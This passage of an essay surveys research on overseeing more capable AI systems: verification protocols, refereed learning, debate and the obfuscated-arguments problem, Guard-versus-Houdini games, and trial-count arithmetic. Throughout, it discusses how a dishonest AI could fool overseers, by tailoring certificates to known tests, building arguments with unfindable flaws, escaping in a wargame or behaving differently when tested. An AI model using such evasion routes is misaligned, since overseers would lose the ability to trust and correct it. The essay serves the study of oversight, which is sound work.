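Now suppose the company sells 10,000 kinds of seal, each with its own cut-off. The certificate contains 20,000 percentages, and estimating them one by one would take about as much data as learning the rule. But the overseers only need to know whether the list as a whole is right, and they can check that by counting how often two tests fall in the same group. In a simplified case, the list spreads the tests evenly over 10,000 groups. Among 1,000 random tests there are about 500,000 pairs, so about 50 pairs should fall in the same group. If half of the groups never occur, there will be about 100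 such pairs. The overseers can easily tell 50 from 100, even though their tests have reached less than a tenth of the groups on the list. The number of tests they need grows only with the square root of the number of groups.

Mutreja and Shafer (2022), in *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms*, later removed the factor of two for a similar class, in which a rule outputs yes inside any of $d$ intervals on a line. Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto (2026), in *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers*, reduced the data needed for that class a little further. The table compares the bounds for $d = 10{,}000$ cut-offs or intervals and an accuracy of $\varepsilon = 0.1$, leaving out constant factors and the effect of the confidence level.

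| Task | Bound | Observations |
|---|---|---|
| Learning the rule | $d/\varepsilon^2$ | 1,000,000 |
| Checking it: Goldwasser and colleagues | $\sqrt{d}\,\ln d/\varepsilon^6$ | 920,000,000 |
| Checking it: Mutreja and Shafer | $\sqrt{d}/\varepsilon^{2.5}$ | 32,000 |
| Checking it: Bun and colleagues | $\sqrt{d}/\varepsilon^2$ | 10,000 |

With the original protocol, checking provably takes fewer observations than learning when $d$ is large enough, but at this size its bound is worse than the bound for learning the rule. The newest protocol needs 100 times fewer observations than learning. It can hardly be improved, because Mutreja and Shafer prove that, without assumptions about the data, checking any class of VC dimension $d$ takes at least on the order of $\sqrt{d}/\varepsilon^2$ observations. Overseers with enough data to learn a class of dimension 100 can therefore hope to check classes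 of dimension at most about 10,000.

Many classes allow a smaller saving. For rules that give the answer yes inside any of $k$ rectangles, the protocol from Bun and colleagues needs about $k^{6/7}(\log k)^n$ observations in $n$ dimensions. Even in two dimensions, the logarithms outweigh the saving until $k$ exceeds about $10^{24}$, though someone may yet find a better protocol. Goldwasser and colleagues also construct a class for which checking takes about as much data as learning. The right answer is always yes, but every rule in the class gives the answer no for half of the items, so the best rule is the one whose "no" items come up least often. To check a proposed rule, the overseers have to find out which items are rare, which is most of the work of learning. The result depends on requiring them to choose a rule from the class, because otherwise they could answer yes every time and never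 be wrong.

These protocols need fresh cases that the AI system cannot foresee, since it could otherwise tailor its certificate to them. An honest system also needs far more data than an ordinary learner. For the 10,000 intervals, Mutreja and Shafer's bound for the honest system is about ten trillion observations. The protocols also check only average error, so the faulty security check that accepts equal numbers would pass easily.

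Goldwasser and colleagues also show that overseers who have only random data can check a system that chooses its own data. The overseers send the system questions, including some whose answers they already know, which the system can't distinguish from the rest. If it answers 10% of questions falsely and the overseers know 50 of the answers, it escapes detection only about once in 200 attempts. The method works for a broad class of rules that researchers believe nobody can learn efficiently from random data alone. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) builds similar protocols for other classes of rules.

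### Two advisers instead of one

Overseers can check much more if they can consult two AI systems with opposing interests. Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2025), in *Refereed Learning*, consider an overseer who must choose the better of two models, for example two that predict how proteins interact, when every laboratory test is expensive. In the simplest version, the overseer picks proteins at random and asks both AI systems for the laboratory results. If their answers differ, the overseer runs one of the disputed tests and then relies entirely on the system that was right.

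One test is enough because the theorem assumes that at least one adviser is honest. If both lied, but about different proteins, the overseer could believe whichever lie the test missed. Canetti and colleagues suggest that such protocols often keep their guarantees when both advisers are trying to win, provided their goals are opposed. Two copies of the same system might not have opposed goals.

Their main protocol is more precise, picking a model whose error is at most $1+\varepsilon$ times that of the better one, even if both errors are tiny. The overseer still looks up only one true answer. With a single adviser, the overseer would have to look up nearly all the true answers. However, the advisers may have to do exponential work, and Canetti and colleagues prove that no general method avoids this.

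Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, extends the idea to reasoning. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person judges which is right. If one claims that a trillion-step computation ends in "yes", it must state what was in the computer's memory halfway through. If the claim is false, at least one half of the computation contains an error, so the opponent names a half that contains one and the process repeats. After 40 rounds, one step is left, and the judge can check it by hand.

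*The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises the general theorem that a judge with limited computing time can settle any question in PSPACE if both debaters play as well as possible. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. It probably includes many that no computer could solve in practice. The overseer's disadvantage in computing would then hardly matter for judging answers, but the theorem assumes that the honest debater can find the error in any false argument.

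### When neither side can find the flaw

A dishonest debater can choose an argument whose error nobody can find. For example, a 600-digit number may be the product of two large primes. Fast tests show that it isn't prime, but no known fast method finds its factors. A debater who claims that it is prime can divide the possible smaller factors into ten ranges and claim that each range contains none. The opponent knows that one of these ten claims is false but not which one, and will usually challenge the wrong one and lose. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) calls this the obfuscated arguments problem. It also came up in earlier experiments with debates that weren't designed to produce it.

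The proposed solution gives the opponent an easier job. One system, the prover, still divides its claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only has to estimate the probability that each subclaim is true. The prover then picks a subclaim, says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low, and divides that subclaim in turn. The prover gains points when it is right about the direction and loses points when it is wrong. In the last round, a person's judgement replaces the estimator's probabilities.

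In the example, the estimator can answer that exactly one range contains a factor and that each range is equally likely to be the one. Every subclaim is then 90% likely to be true, although the estimator is certain that the number isn't prime. The prover doesn't know where the factor is either, so it cannot reliably point to a mistake in these probabilities, and it gains almost nothing from the false claim.

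Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees. For every dishonest prover, there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average reward low without needing vastly more computing than the prover. And an honest prover can earn a reward above a known minimum, if it knows the answers to all its own subclaims and its argument is stable. An argument has stability $\rho$ if

$$\Pr[\text{conclusion changes}] \le \rho\,\varepsilon$$

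whenever each subclaim has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong.

For example, a reviewer might conclude that a drug works because two thirds of the studies support that conclusion. Overturning the majority means discrediting a quarter of the favourable studies, so $\rho$ is 4, however many studies there are. A proof with 1,000 steps is far less stable. One wrong step ruins it, so $\rho$ is 1,000, and a one in 1,000 chance of error at each step could be enough to make the proof certain to be wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving such arguments to computer proof checkers and using debate for claims that rest on a lot of uncertain evidence.

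If an honest prover has no stable argument, it loses. This protects the overseers from false claims, but they also miss some true ones.

The protocol also requires a lot of computation. The estimator's work grows with the number of subclaims $q$ as $q\,2^{3q}$, so going from two subclaims per round to ten multiplies it by about 84 million if nothing else changes. The guarantees concern average rewards, so the judge can still be wrong about a particular question. They also assume that training brings both systems close to their best strategies and that the person's final judgement is correct. Arguments about oversight can themselves be hard to check. The original version of the main theorem defined stability incorrectly, and three of the paper's current authors found and corrected the error.

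The estimator in the theorem is built from the prover and queries it many times. An overseer using this protocol would therefore depend on a second system about as capable as the first, and on training that keeps the two opposed. That may be achievable, but safety would then come from this arrangement rather than from the first system having only a small lead over its overseer.

### Guards and Houdinis

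What happens if the overseer is weaker? Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from getting past it. For each model's general ability they used its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two models. The ratings follow the Elo system from chess, in which the chance that the Guard wins is

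$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}},$$

where $E_H$ and $E_G$ are the two players' ratings. A player who is 400 points ahead wins ten games out of eleven.

The models played both roles, and Engels and colleagues used the results to give each model two more ratings per game, one as Guard and one as Houdini. They fitted lines to show how these ratings rise with general ability, then used the lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed if the overseen system were 400 points above its overseer in general ability. The estimates assume the overseer can work in stages, all of which must succeed. In each stage, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one until that model can be trusted too.

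| Game | The Guard's task | Estimated success at a gap of 400 points |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one traitor among six players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

The figure for debate is the least impressive of the four, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time. In the other games, random play by the Guard would almost never succeed.

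The games are also rather artificial. In the backdoor game, stronger models won more often because more of their hidden flaws worked, but the flaws that worked were no harder to spot. In the wargame, another language model decided whether the simulated AI had escaped. All the models are also old by now. *The Oversight Game* reports a similar pattern from a 2024 study in which weak models judged stronger ones. This oversight worked in some settings but failed when the gap in ability became too large.

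A cap on the lead can't be converted into Elo points, because Elo ratings depend only on who wins, not by how much. A runner who wins every race by a hundredth of a second will keep gaining rating points on the others. So a superintelligence could be far more than 400 points ahead of its overseers on a task where the data limit allows it only a slightly lower error.

The games are more informative about where extra ability stops helping. Engels and colleagues first tested their method on a game in which two players take turns adding between one and four to a running count, and whoever says "21" wins. A player who reaches 1, 6, 11 or 16 can always reach the next of these numbers and finally 21. Once a model had found this strategy, greater general ability no longer improved its results. The estimates for the four oversight games assume that skill does not level off in this way. They are too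 pessimistic if a Houdini's skill levels off, as it would if a low data limit left nothing more to find, and too optimistic if the Guard's levels off first.

### Thirty thousand clean trials

The theorems that limit a superintelligence also limit its overseers. Suppose they want to be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses. A system that failed exactly that often would get through $n$ independent trials without a failure with probability $0.9999^n$. For this to be no more than 5%, the overseers need

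$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.9999} \approx 30{,}000$$

trials, all of them clean. If one trial fails, they need about 47,000 in total. A more intelligent overseer with nothing but the results of these trials would need just as many.

A failure rate of one in 10,000 isn't especially low, because a system used a million times a day would fail 100 times a day. Engels and colleagues mention that American regulators want nuclear reactors to suffer core damage less than once in 10,000 years of operation. By the same arithmetic, showing from experience alone that reactors meet this target would take 30,000 reactor-years without core damage.

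Engineers get around this by testing parts separately and working out how they combine. If two safeguards each fail less than once in 100 uses, about 300 clean trials of each can show this, again with 95% confidence. If their failures are independent, both will fail together less than once in 10,000 uses. But an intelligent opponent could look for a single action that defeats both, so the failures would no longer be independent. Overseers can also save trials if they know where failures would occur. If all the failures fall within a known 1% of situations, 300 clean trials in those situations give as much assurance as 30,000 trials across all situations. But to know where failures would occur, overseers need an understanding of the system that trials alone will not give them.

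The trials also have to be representative, meaning that the system faces the same range of situations as in real use and behaves the same way. If it acts differently when people test it, even a million clean trials show only how it behaves in tests. Overseers would then need other evidence, such as records of real use or an understanding of how the system works inside.

Training an automatic checker takes data too. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) considers checkers that judge written reasoning step by step. Learning a checker whose error rate is within $\varepsilon$ of the best of $|H|$ candidates takes on the order of $\ln|H|/\varepsilon^2$ labelled examples. If it takes 1,000 bits to pick out the right checker and $\varepsilon$ is 1%, that is about seven million examples, which someone has to label correctly.

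### Agreeing on what to check

Overseers also have to tell an AI what they want. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) models people and AI systems as agents who exchange messages until they nearly agree about a list of objectives. It proves that in the worst case, the number of bits they must exchange grows at least in proportion to the number of objectives, no matter how rational the agents are or how much computing power they have.

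Stating how much one objective matters, on a scale from 0 to 1 and to within about 0.001, takes ten bits, so a million unrelated objectives take ten million. A person who answered one yes-or-no question every five seconds, eight hours a day, would need almost five years to supply them. If 1,000 of those ratings determined all the rest, the same person would need less than two days. Nayebi's bound is for the worst case, and people's values surely have some structure that a system could learn from books. But where values lack that structure, a superintelligence can't work out the missing bits by thinking harder. Nayebi recommends agreeing on fewer objectives and concentrating oversight on the situations where mistakes would do most harm.

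### Marking work that is better than the marker's

Overseers often judge an AI system by comparing its answers with people's. If the system is more accurate than those people, the comparison counts some of its correct answers as mistakes. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) shows how to detect that a system is more accurate than the people it is compared with, even if nobody knows the right answers.

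The method begins with how often the labellers agree with one another. Suppose they all have the same accuracy $a$, and that when one of them is right about a case, the others are at least as likely as usual to be right about it. Any two of them are then both right at least $a^2$ of the time. They agree whenever both are right, so

$$a \le \sqrt{\text{rate of agreement}}.$$

If two labellers agree on 81% of cases, their accuracy is at most 90%.

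The next step is to compare the system with the labellers' majority answer. Suppose they match on 93% of cases. Some of these matches may be shared mistakes, but the system may also be right in cases where the majority is wrong. If that happens at least as often as the shared mistakes, the system's accuracy is at least 93%, which is at least three percentage points better than the average labeller's. With a finite number of cases, both figures also need a margin for chance.

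The certificate doesn't require the overseers to solve a single case correctly, which makes it attractive for judging a superintelligence. But the assumption about shared mistakes is hard to check without knowing the right answers. That assumption could easily fail for a system that has learned from people's labels, which may have learned their mistakes too, and it would fail for a system that gives the answers people expect. The certificate also covers average accuracy, so it doesn't tell the overseers which of the disputed answers to believe.

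### Three gaps

An overseer can be at a disadvantage to an AI system in three ways, and a data limit has different implications for each.

| Gap | Example | What can narrow it | What a data limit says |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data the overseer lacks | Results of experiments that only the AI system has seen | Access to the records, or repeating the experiments | Each side has its own limit, and the gap is the difference |
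| Inferences the overseer cannot make | A proof that follows from known axioms | More computing or a better method | The gap is at most the overseer's error minus the limit for the overseer's data |
| Claims the overseer cannot check | "None of these ranges contains a factor" | Certificates, debate, formal proof | Nothing directly |

The first two add up to the cap on the lead. The third can be small when the lead is large, as with a long proof that a computer can check, and it can be large when there is no lead. Suppose an overseer and an AI system each answer 100 yes-or-no questions and each get 70 right. Both are right on 50, only the overseer is right on 20, only the system is right on 20, and both are wrong on 10. The lead is zero, but they disagree on 40 questions. If the overseer can check the disputed answers, together they get 90 right. If not, the overseer has no way to tell which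 20 of the system's 40 conflicting answers to accept.
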